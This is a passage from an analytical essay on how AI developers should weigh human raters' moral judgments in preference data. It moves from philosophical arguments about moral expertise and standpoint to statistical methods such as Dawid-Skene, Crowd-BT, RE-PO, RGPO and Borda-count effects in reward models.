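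Coyne chooses among these roles by asking what would make an answer correct. He treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so he considers the poll appropriate for it, and he would let developers decide tone. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the question, he rules out the evidence role and leaves the choice to the developer or the public. A developer who believes in moral facts may reject this last step and look for people who are better at discovering those facts.

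### Whether some people judge morally better

Several leading British philosophers of the last century thought that philosophers were not moral experts. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, recalls that A. J. Ayer took moral judgments to express attitudes, which cannot be true or false, and that C. D. Broad denied that moral philosophers had any special information about right and wrong. Singer had argued against this view in his 1972 article "Moral Experts". He wrote that philosophers understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument, which helps them avoid confusion. In *Writings on an Ethical Life*, he says that someone who knows the arguments and has ample time to gather information should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks both. This argument supports giving raters more time and information as much as it supports hiring philosophers.

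John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying the verdicts of competent moral judges. Because he meant to use these verdicts as grounds for accepting principles, he defined competence by four traits that don't require a judge to accept the right principles already. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence. She knows what an average person knows about the world, along with the facts of the case. She is reasonable, meaning she looks for arguments on both sides, will reconsider her opinion and tries to allow for her biases. She also understands the interests at stake, from experience where possible and otherwise by imagining what they mean to the people who have them. Rawls thought that people of any race, class or group could have these traits.

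He counted such a person's verdict only under certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from her answer, must have examined the facts and must feel certain. All the parties must have had a chance to state their side. Competent judges at other times and places must also have reached the same verdict on similar cases.

Paid rating often breaks these conditions. A rater who may lose work if she fails gold questions has something to fear from her answer, so the test can distort the judgment it is meant to check. The requirement of a stable consensus is harder to apply to AI training. Rawls set aside cases that split competent judges because he wanted firm data for testing principles. NVIDIA's filter likewise set aside its most divided items, but a developer's model will have to answer the disputed questions too.

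In a podcast interview, Pierson and Gibert's *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes two ways of relying on someone else's moral judgment. In impure deference, one person trusts another because the other knows more non-moral facts. In pure deference, both know the same facts, but one still trusts the other's moral judgment. McGrath's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is immoral because his wife told him so. His attitude seems odd, but McGrath finds nothing wrong with it in principle, provided that moral questions have correct answers. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that it seems odd because deferring to an equal would be suspicious on any subject.

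Unequal weights are easier to justify through impure deference, which means deferring to someone because they know more of the relevant facts. In the case of the man keeping a terminal diagnosis from his father, a nurse who has worked with dying patients may know how often they guess the truth and how they react. That is a reason to give her label more weight, or to tell the other raters what she knows. Giving a philosopher more weight once everybody has the same facts would be pure deference, which needs evidence that philosophers make better moral judgments.

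Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgments are more resistant to irrelevant influences. Their *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. Their 2015 paper, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

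Each participant read two versions of a puzzle in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone uses a lever to drop a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% when it came second. The size of these order effects did not differ significantly between philosophers and other participants. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were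 42% and 52%. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that specialists were more affected by order.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone or no one. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers and 83% of other participants chose the gamble. When equivalent options described how many would be saved, 32% of philosophers and 43% of other participants did. Half of all participants had to wait at least 15 seconds and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not measurably reduce either effect.

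These results show how stable the answers were on two kinds of puzzle, not whether they were morally accurate. Rawls would not have counted the answers as considered judgments, since he excluded hypothetical cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also failed to replicate one of their 2012 findings, that the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers accepted. They cite research in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than comparison groups did. A developer might therefore ask philosophers to criticise its rating guidelines, but it has little reason to give extra weight to their quick choices between two answers. Varying the order in which raters see the answers would be a cheaper way to protect against order effects.

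### The circularity objection

McGrath argues that we have no uncontroversial way to check someone's moral judgment, whereas we can check a weather forecaster against the weather. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out her argument before disputing part of it. McGrath allows that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but she thinks nobody can currently identify them. Philosophers have studied these questions for a long time without coming to agree, and the people whom different traditions admire also disagree.

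The objection applies to gold questions because, when such a question is moral, its fixed answer is someone's moral judgment. A rater who passes has shown that she agrees with that person. This is enough if she is meant to serve as a proxy, but not if she is meant to provide independent moral evidence.

Rawls avoids the most obvious form of the circle by leaving verdicts out of his definition, but the traits he lists may still bring in a moral view. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert always depend on some moral theory. Someone who believes that morality consists in obeying scripture could replace Rawls's imaginative sympathy with knowledge of scripture, and most of the town's raters might then qualify while most outsiders failed. Rawls defended his traits by saying that they help people find things out. This works well for intelligence and information,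 which are useful in every inquiry, but for sympathy he could say only that people believe it is necessary for fair decisions.

O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, accepts some of this circularity. He defends Rawls against the charge of subjectivism by pointing out that the method relies on consensus among competent judges, and he argues that everyone must eventually appeal to some moral consensus. This argument may be enough to justify a gold question about gratuitous cruelty. It helps less with the items where a developer most needs to choose weights, because careful people disagree about them.

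A more practical approach is for developers to look for faults they can detect without first settling the moral question, such as inconsistency. A rater who objects to a joke about a priest but accepts the same joke about an imam should be able to explain the difference. Singer makes a similar argument about charity. Most people think it wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn people who fail to save a distant child at similar cost. He concedes that someone could restore consistency by giving up either belief. Similarly, a developer can infer from the rater's two labels that she has probably made a mistake, but not which label to correct. A rater can also be consistent and still have bad moral judgment. The philosopher David Killoren, whom Sherman discusses, argues that defenders of slavery need not have contradicted themselves.

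False information is easier to deal with, because the developer can correct it and ask again. Suppose the sixteen townspeople thought the joke referred to a real priest who had dementia. If they change their labels after learning that he is fictional, the developer should give their first labels no weight. Many defenders of slavery relied on false claims about race, which gives later generations a reason to distrust their judgments.

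Opponents of abolition often had money at stake as well. McGrath came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to think profits from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment. Sherman observes that no independent moral check supports this belief. The support comes from other subjects, where financial interests demonstrably lead people into error. This seems to me the right kind of evidence for reducing a rater's weight, because it doesn't depend on her verdict.

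McGrath still doubts that anyone can point to a current controversy in which only one side depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively offers same-sex marriage and equality between men and women as examples. Even if he is right, checks for these faults mostly justify reducing the weight of particular labels, because many people on both sides of a moral dispute will pass them.

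### Extra weight for the people a harm affects

Standpoint theory holds that people's social position affects what they are able to know. Coyne applies it to raters, arguing that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. A developer looking for evidence of harm therefore needs a wide range of people more than a proportional sample. In a proportional sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 0.2% of the population would supply two raters, too few to reveal much about the harms its members face.

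An invented example shows why affected people's labels might deserve extra weight. Suppose that affected people notice a real harm 80% of the time and outsiders notice it 15% of the time, and that both groups report a harm that isn't there 10% of the time. A label of "harmful" from an affected person is then eight times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't. A label of "harmless" from an outsider is very weak evidence, since outsiders give it 85% of the time when the harm is real and 90% of the time when it isn't. If one affected person reports a harm and ten outsiders don't, and all eleven judged independently, the labels together favour a real harm by about 4.5 to 1, even though a majority vote would find no harm.

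Another argument is based on fairness. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers, as when prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. Coyne notes that groups may suffer such an injustice if a community excludes them from its judgments about matters of fact. A developer risks committing this injustice when it discards a minority's labels as outliers merely because other raters didn't see the same harm. This objection would apply even if the labels made no difference to the trained model.

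The most serious difficulty is that affected people have a stake in the answer. Rawls's conditions conflict here, since he valued direct experience of the interests in a case but excluded judges who stood to gain personally from the verdict. The townspeople know how the joke feels to believers, but they have a stake in the verdict, as do comedians and perhaps former believers who find such jokes a relief. If affected people's judgments get extra weight, all of these groups can claim it, and deciding whose stake matters most is a large part of the original moral question.

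The developer could reduce the problem by splitting the question, asking believers whether the joke hurts and how badly, and then asking a broader panel whether a harm of that size is reason enough for the model to refuse. Believers would have extra weight only on the first question, and the panel might still dismiss what they reported. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions, and he accepts that someone must then decide how much each result counts. That decision, too, could belong to the developer, to people with relevant knowledge or to the public.

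Extra weight should also depend on raters' experience, and group membership is only a rough guide to that. A religious believer who has never been mocked for their faith may know less about the effects of such mockery than someone outside the religion who has counselled its victims. Rawls objected to defining competence by race or class when these had no known connection with gaining knowledge. A standpoint theorist can reply that experiencing a harm does have such a connection, but this reply supports asking raters what they have experienced instead of inferring it from their demographic data.

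### Equal weight

McGrath's argument is one reason to weight everyone equally. If nobody can identify the better moral judges, each person should treat others as equals in moral judgment and give their opinions about as much weight as her own. A developer who weights people unequally without a good reason is then probably just favouring those who agree with it.

Sherman shows how demanding it is to give other people's moral judgments equal weight. Anyone who does so must conclude that they are probably wrong whenever a large majority disagrees with them. A 2014 Gallup poll found Americans closely divided on abortion, so they should more or less suspend judgment on it. But a large majority thought human cloning wrong, and Sherman, who tentatively saw nothing inherently wrong with it, would have had to become confident that it was. He also guesses that most people in the world oppose same-sex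 marriage, and equal weight would then count against his support for it.

The history of slavery strengthens the objection. Killoren suggests that most people who ever lived may have found slavery acceptable. If so, counting everyone equally would favour it. Sherman doubts that most people did, partly because the surviving records come mainly from the powerful, who profited from slavery. He also thinks people today have grounds to discount the views of slavery's defenders, because those defenders held false beliefs. Both replies make sense, but accepting the second means giving those defenders' views less weight than other people's.

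Equal votes have a different justification, which is less vulnerable to this objection. A citizen can think her neighbour badly mistaken and still accept that his vote should count as much as hers, because they must both live under the same rules. In Coyne's authority role, people likewise get equal weight because they have equal standing, even if some judge better than others. A majority can still vote for something cruel, so Coyne allows limits on what a panel may decide. For example, its verdict on harm must at least be a reasonable view of what harm is.

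Anyone who argues for equal weight must also say which population it applies to. In the national poll, giving every citizen equal weight meant weighting the labels unequally, because the people who supplied them were not representative of the country.

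## Statistical theory of estimating reliability from agreement

A developer who uses raters as proxies or as sources of evidence has good reason to give more weight to the accurate ones. If each item has one true answer and the developer knows how often each rater finds it, a simple formula gives the right weights. The developer usually has no answer key, so they have to estimate accuracy from how often raters agree. This can work well against careless raters, but it can also give someone with a sincere minority view the same score as someone who guesses on most items.

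### Weights when accuracy is known

Suppose several raters judge a preference pair independently, and A and B are equally likely to be the better answer beforehand. A rater who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so the best way to combine the raters is a weighted vote in which each one has the weight

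ln( p / (1 − p) ).

*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) uses the same product, written in terms of the probability that a rater flips the true preference.

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The first outweighs five of the second kind (2.03 in total) but not six (2.43). Using accuracy itself as the weight would be a mistake, because two raters at 60% would then outvote the one at 90%, although she would be right in 80% of these disputes. An unweighted majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the best rater alone.

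A rater with 50% accuracy has a weight of zero. Below 50%, the weight is negative because the opposite of her choice is more likely to be right.

These weights are for inferring the true answer, not for multiplying the loss. If the 90% rater chooses A and five 60% raters choose B, the total weight favors A by 0.17, which gives a 54% probability that A is better. The developer can train on that probability directly, much as *WebGPT* treated ties as 50% labels.

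### Raters who make the same mistakes

Adding up the weights is correct only if the raters err independently. Raters who read the same misleading instructions, or who grew up with the same misconception, will often be wrong together. As with the twenty townspeople, n equally accurate raters whose errors have a correlation of r between every pair have an effective sample size of only

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

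Fifty raters with a correlation of r = 0.2 are equivalent to 4.6 independent raters. Hiring more raters can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 5.

Ignoring the correlation between raters makes the inferred answer look far too certain. Suppose fifty raters, each right 60% of the time, split 30 to 20 in favour of A. If they are independent, A has a 98% probability of being the better answer. A rough correction, which shrinks the total weight in proportion to the effective number of raters, lowers this to 59%.

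The developer can't measure the correlation between raters' errors from agreement alone, because good raters also agree when they are both right. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.24, also agree on 68% of items.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on medical records, where nobody may know a patient's true response. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway, by alternating between inferring the answers and scoring the observers. Applied to raters in its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

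1. For each item, take the share of votes for each answer as a first guess at the probability that this answer is true.
2. Score each rater by averaging the probabilities of the answers she gave.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item, using the log-odds weights that follow from the new scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters judge the same 100 preference pairs. They err independently and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, but the developer doesn't know this. The table gives the number of items on which each rater would, on average, disagree with the other two.

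| Rater who disagrees with the other two | Items | Probability that the majority is right, first guess | Same probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 100% | 98% |
| The 60% rater | 30 | 67% | 96% |
| The 80% rater | 14 | 67% | 77% |
| The 90% rater | 12 | 67% | 40% |

In the first round, the raters score 77%, 77% and 71%. The weakest rater disagrees with the other two most often, so her answers get less weight. The others then get more credit on the items where they disagreed with her, which raises their scores and lowers hers further. After seven rounds the best rater's score is still only 86%, but the scores settle at 90%, 80% and 60%. On the 12 items where the best rater disagrees with both of the others, the procedure ends up using that rater's answer instead of the majority's.

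Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximisation (EM), and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". Each round leaves the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the starting guess can matter.

Dawid and Skene's full model replaces the single score with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a rater gives each label for each true category. Suppose a rater labels 95% of harmful answers harmful, but also 30% of harmless ones. Her label "harmful" is about three times as likely if the answer is harmful, and her label "harmless" is 14 times as likely if it is harmless. The natural logs of these ratios give the labels weights of 1.15 and 2.64. The developer can therefore correct for a rater's tendency to overreport harm without discarding her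 labels.

### Preference pairs and rationality

Dawid and Skene's method infers each item's answer separately. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the idea to comparisons by giving every answer a score r and every rater k a reliability ηₖ. Their model is known as Crowd-BT, after Bradley and Terry. The probability that rater k prefers A to B is

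ηₖ · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − ηₖ) · σ(r(B) − r(A)).

Luo and colleagues later put the same expression inside DPO.

The scores link different comparisons. If many raters prefer A to B and B to C, a rater who prefers C to A will get a lower reliability estimate even if nobody else compared those two answers. This is useful for preference data, where many pairs have only one label, but it makes a rater's estimated reliability depend on whether a single scale of quality fits everyone.

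*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) objects that the search procedure used for Crowd-BT isn't guaranteed to converge. In its model, a rater makes an informed judgment with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. This is the Crowd-BT formula with q = 2η − 1, so an η of 0.9 becomes a q of 0.8. But q can't be negative, so a rater who disagrees with everyone can at worst have no weight, whereas under Crowd-BT her votes could count against her own view.

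Aczel and colleagues also start from a prior assumption about how reliable raters usually are, which protects raters who have given few labels. For example, suppose the prior counts as ten earlier labels, eight of them informed. If only one of a new rater's five labels seems informed, her estimated reliability is 9 out of 15, or 60%, instead of 20%. After 500 labels, the prior has little effect on the estimate.

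Other models give each rater a rationality parameter β instead of a reliability. According to Liu and colleagues, the probability that she prefers A to B is then

σ( β · (r(A) − r(B)) ).

A rater with a rationality β of 0 chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the higher-scoring answer more consistently. With a β of 0.5, she picks it 62% of the time when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 4 and over 99% when they differ by 10. A rater with a Crowd-BT reliability of 0.9 picks it at most 90% of the time, however obvious the choice. Rationality therefore describes a rater who struggles with close calls, whereas Crowd-BT's reliability allows for mistakes on any comparison, such as clicking the wrong button. The scale of β is arbitrary, since doubling every rater's β and halving every score changes no prediction, so the developer has to fix the average β.

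Liu and colleagues point out that a single β per rater is restrictive, because someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Some models let β vary with the kind of prompt, and others predict it from the rater's background, including demographic data. Predicting β from background is risky for moral judgments. If members of a religious minority disagree with the shared scores, the model can record their disagreement as low rationality and predict the same low rationality for the next member who joins.

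Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater with two parameters. β measures how deliberately the rater chooses, and λ measures how close the rater's own scoring of the answers is to the true scoring. They note that in RLHF, λ can be read as a person's alignment with the general population. A careless rater has a low β, while a careful rater with unusual values has a high β and a low λ. The model therefore separates carelessness from unusual values, which a single reliability score would combine, but it still treats the population's values as the truth.

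### How RE-PO computes a weight

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply Crowd-BT's formula while training a language model. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice being the true preference, and let η be her reliability. There are two ways in which she could have produced her label. Either it matches the true preference and she reported it correctly, with probability pη, or the true preference is the opposite and she got it wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − η). The weight is the first as a share of the total:

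w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ).

Rearranged, this is the log-odds rule again:

ln( w / (1 − w) ) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) + ln( η / (1 − η) ).

The model in training acts as a second rater, whose opinion the method adds to the human one. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.2, a rater with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.69 and one with a reliability of 0.6 gets 0.27. Each label then enters the loss in both directions:

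L = −Σ [ w · ln p + (1 − w) · ln(1 − p) ].

At a weight of 0.27, the loss gives the opposite label more weight, 0.73. The loss is smallest when p equals w, so a model at 20% still moves in the rater's direction, up towards 27%. Her label's pull on the score difference is proportional to w − p, which is 0.07 here. It would be 0.49 if her reliability were 0.9, and 0.80 in ordinary DPO. The pull reverses only if her reliability is below one half, so Cao and colleagues aren't quite right to describe very low weights as flipping the direction of training.

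The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average weight of her labels and repeats the calculation with the updated model. In practice it updates after each small batch of data, keeping 90% of the old estimate and taking 10% from the new labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each rater's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that already gives the true preference probabilities, at least some of which differ from 50%. Under these conditions, the likelihood peaks only at the true reliability. But a developer with such a model would hardly need the raters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

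One experiment treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random noise to copies of the data. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones as the noise increased, which is good evidence that the method can detect random errors. The experiment had no group of raters who consistently held another view, so it doesn't show what happens when there is one.

Some of their training data had no rater identifiers, so they treated all the labels as coming from one rater. Every label then has the same η, and differences in weight come entirely from the model's own preferences. The method can still detect a reversed label on an easy question, but on a contested moral question it gives less weight to whoever disagrees with the model.

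### How RGPO uses consensus

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training, from the votes alone. Their method, RGPO, uses Dawid and Skene's procedure with three possible true answers: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Each rater therefore has a three-by-three confusion matrix. If Cₜₖ is the probability that she gives label k when the truth is t, each round updates it as

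Cₜₖ = (total probability of t on the items she labelled k) / (total probability of t on all the items she labelled).

A rater's reliability score q is the average of the three diagonal entries, which give her rate of correct answers for each possible true answer. The method trains on the most probable answer for each item and drops items whose most probable answer is a tie. The share of ties rose from about 12% under unweighted voting to 29% in one dataset and 32% in another, so RGPO, like NVIDIA's filter, removes many of the most contested items.

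The remaining items get a consensus weight. Leaving out votes for a tie, let P be the share of the total reliability score that belongs to raters who chose A. Then

The binary entropy of P is H = −P · log₂P − (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P). The multiplier is ½ · (tanh(s) + 1), where s = 1 − H.

H measures disagreement, from 0 when the raters are unanimous to 1 when they are evenly split. The tanh function compresses the differences. With equally reliable raters, a five-to-nothing vote gives a multiplier of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.51, so the contested item keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous one.

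RGPO weights raters by reliability in two ways. When it infers the answer, the confusion matrices work like log-odds weights, so a rater who is right 90% of the time can count more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. When it measures consensus, it uses the reliability scores themselves, so the 90% rater counts only 1.5 times as much as the 60% rater.

Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single correct answer on the raters. But their method scores each rater by how well she matches that summary, and it gives lower-scoring raters less influence on the next estimate of it.

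They also argue that raters who happen to judge many ambiguous items won't be penalised unfairly. This is partly right, because when an item's probabilities are near 50%, raters on either side of a disagreement lose little. But as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes, Dawid and Skene's model doesn't account for difficulty. Suppose two equally skilled raters are right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones. If four fifths of the first rater's items are easy and four fifths of the second rater's are hard, their accuracies are 89% and 71%. Their log-odds weights are then 2.09 and 0.90, and the second rater's lower weight applies to her easy items too.

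Both methods estimated reliabilities for the 227 raters in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, with very different results. Most of RE-PO's estimates were near 1, with a tail of much lower ones, and the main cluster moved closer to 1 when Cao and colleagues chose a higher starting value. RGPO's scores averaged 0.646, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. Part of the gap is because RGPO's score includes ties, so random guessing scores about a third instead of a half. A reliability score therefore depends on both the rater and the model behind it, and a cut-off such as 0.6 would mean different things in the two systems.

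Some scores are weak evidence about individual raters. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items. Their other dataset, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, has no rater identifiers, so they used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity. The six "raters" scored between 0.479 and 0.699, but each may combine the work of many people.

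### A sincere minority

Suppose most raters share one set of moral views, and a minority agrees with them on 70% of items but sincerely holds the opposite view on the other 30%. All raters are equally careful, and each person's label matches their own considered view 90% of the time.

If the majority is large enough to determine the inferred answers, its members will have an estimated reliability close to 0.90. A member of the minority matches the inferred answer on 90% of the shared items but only 10% of the disputed ones, so her estimate is

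0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Her log-odds weight drops from 2.20 to 0.66. The lower weight also applies to the shared items, where she is as accurate as anyone. On a question about a dangerous medicine, for example, it would take four raters like her to outweigh one member of the majority, because she disagrees with the majority on other items.

A careless rater can earn the same score as the sincere dissenter by judging 40% of the items with 90% accuracy and tossing a coin on the rest. Dawid and Skene's method in its simplest form would then give the two raters equal weights. An agreement test like OpenAI's can also give them the same score.

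The method also produces false certainty on the disputed items. If seven members of the majority choose A and three members of the minority choose B, the weights favour A by 15.4 to 2.0, or odds of about 650,000 to 1, even though three careful people in ten disagree. Training on the share of votes would instead give A a probability of 70%.

In RE-PO, a minority rater's loss of weight can reinforce itself. Suppose the model has learned the majority's view and gives her label on a disputed item a probability of 0.1. At the starting reliability of 0.9, the label has a weight of 0.50. Low weights reduce her estimated reliability, and at 0.66 the same label would have a weight of only 0.18. Her labels then influence the model less, and it moves further towards the majority. On a shared item where the model is undecided, her pull is 0.16 and a majority member's is 0.40.

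A confusion matrix reduces a minority rater's influence differently. Suppose the majority considers all the disputed answers harmful, the minority considers them harmless, and half the shared items are harmful. The matrix then records a minority rater as often labeling harmful answers harmless. Her "harmful" labels keep a weight of 1.67, while her "harmless" labels have a weight of 0.65. This preserves more of her evidence about real dangers, but it still treats her moral view as a pattern of errors.

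### What agreement can identify

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. The parameters of Dawid and Skene's model are identifiable only under certain conditions. Nobody understood these conditions when Dawid and Skene proposed their algorithm, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Later work proved identifiability in simple cases, such as when each rater has a single accuracy.

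In that simple case a few lines of algebra show why agreement can be enough. Let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rater. If two raters err independently and agree on a share a of the items, then

2a − 1 = c₁ · c₂.

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to solve for either rater's accuracy. Three raters give three equations with three unknowns. The pairs of raters in the earlier table agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of items, so the products of their c values are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The best rater is in the first two pairs, so the square of her c is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64. Her c is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%.

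But a c of −0.8 fits just as well. Then the three raters are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, and every inferred answer is reversed. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) explains that several papers rule this out by requiring the raters' average accuracy to be above one half. That requirement can't be checked from the votes alone.

For the estimates to be correct, several things must therefore hold:

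- Each item has one true answer, which is the same for every rater.
- Raters err independently once that answer is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption.
- Each rater's error rates are the same on every item.
- Enough raters judge the same items, and at least three of them do better or worse than chance.
- Raters are right more often than not on average.

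A large group with a shared error breaks the second and third conditions. Suppose the majority in the minority example is wrong about the disputed 30%, perhaps because of a false belief about a medicine. The majority's true accuracy is then 0.66 and the minority's is 0.90. The votes are unchanged, so the method still estimates 0.90 for the majority and 0.66 for the minority. This ranking is backwards, even though average accuracy is 73%, well above one half, if the majority makes up 70% of the raters. Hiring more people from the same pool would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

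The permutation-based model relaxes the third condition by letting accuracy vary between items. It assumes instead that raters can be ranked from best to worst, with better raters doing at least as well on every item, and that items have the same order of difficulty for every rater. A minority with different values breaks this assumption too. Its members match the majority's answer 90% of the time on shared items but only 10% of the time on disputed ones. They therefore do better than a rater who is right 75% of the time on every item when the items are shared, and worse when they are disputed, so no single ranking of raters is possible.

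### Gold questions, difficulty and groups

If the developer has gold questions, it can fix the probability of each known answer at 1 while the procedure infers the rest. Even a few gold questions can rule out the solution in which every answer is reversed, and they can expose a shared factual error that voting would hide. Scoring an individual rater takes more. With 20 gold questions, a rater who is right 90% of the time will typically score between 83% and 97%, which gives weights from 1.6 to 3.5. The developer should therefore combine a short test with a prior or with the rater's other labels.

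The choice of gold questions determines what the test measures. If they all come from the shared 70% of items, the minority raters score 90% and recover their full weight. If they come from all the items and follow the majority's view, the same raters score 66% again, now against answers the developer has endorsed. Gold questions meant to measure how careful raters are should have answers that people on both sides of the moral dispute accept.

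Models of item difficulty reduce the penalty for disagreeing on items that divide raters. Gupta and Narayanan, for example, let a rater's probability of flipping the true preference depend on the pair. If such a model estimates that everyone is only 60% accurate on a disputed item, the vote of seven to three favours A by about 5 to 1 instead of 650,000 to 1, and the three dissenters' estimated reliability falls less. But raters can also disagree when each side finds its own answer obvious and would repeat it whenever asked. The model would then give an uncertain estimate of one answer when there are really two. It is also unclear when models with item difficulty are identifiable, as *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* points out.

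A more direct remedy is to assume several latent groups, each with its own answer to every item, and measure reliability within each group. The procedure must then also infer the probability that each rater belongs to each group. In the example, members of the minority would match their own group's answers 90% of the time and get a weight of 2.20.

Evidence for such groups comes from how often low-scoring raters agree with one another. A sincere minority member and an independently careless rater with 66% accuracy would each agree with a given majority member on about 63% of items, so agreement with the majority can't be used to distinguish them. But two minority members would agree with each other on 82% of items, and two careless raters on only 55%. If each pair judged 100 items in common, the typical error in these figures would be 4 or 5 percentage points, small enough to tell the pairs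 apart. A developer could check this before removing any raters. High agreement would show that the raters' errors are not independent, though it wouldn't prove that they share values.

Preference datasets rarely have this much overlap between raters. NVIDIA's 2025 dataset has 20 to 30 votes per person, so two raters would seldom have judged even a handful of the same items. A developer who wants to detect groups of raters has to plan for overlap by giving many people the same items and recording who gave each answer.

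The developer must also decide how many groups to allow. If there are too few, minorities still look unreliable, and if there are too many, a handful of careless people may become their own group. Liu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average preference, a separate one for each group or person, or a compromise that no group finds terrible. Once each group has its own inferred answer, a reliability score measures how faithfully a rater expresses her group's view, but not how much that view should count against another group's.

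## Social choice theory of weighting groups with different values

Social choice theory addresses how much one group's view should count against another's. It compares the properties of rules that turn many voters' rankings of options into one collective choice. In AI training, the raters are the voters and the possible answers are the options.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose an AI could now give three answers to the man who wants to keep a terminal diagnosis from his father. In A, it helps him keep the secret. In B, it also helps, but first suggests finding out how much his father wants to know. In C, it declines and urges him to tell the truth. All the raters are careful, and 55% of them rank the answers A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, C, A.

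In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that fitting one score per answer to a mixed group of raters ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the other answers. A reward model fitted to these raters' labels can therefore give B the highest score even when the same majority prefers A to both B and C.

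| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B comes first because everyone prefers it to C, while 45% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the general result. At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rates have the same average as its real ones. Here the reward model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time and C 82% of the time. These rates average 72.5%, as do the true rates of 45% and 100%. A single scale of quality can't match both true rates, so the model overstates B's support against A by 18 percentage points.

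The theorem assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The even spread affects the result, because A would get the highest score if raters compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared either of the other pairs. A developer that chooses which pairs to show therefore also chooses how much each pair counts.

Giving the group that favours A a majority of the weight may not be enough to put A first. If that group holds a share g of the total weight, A's Borda count is g and B's is 1 − g/2, so A comes first only if g is above two thirds. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority backs. The usual criticism is that it rewards bland answers.

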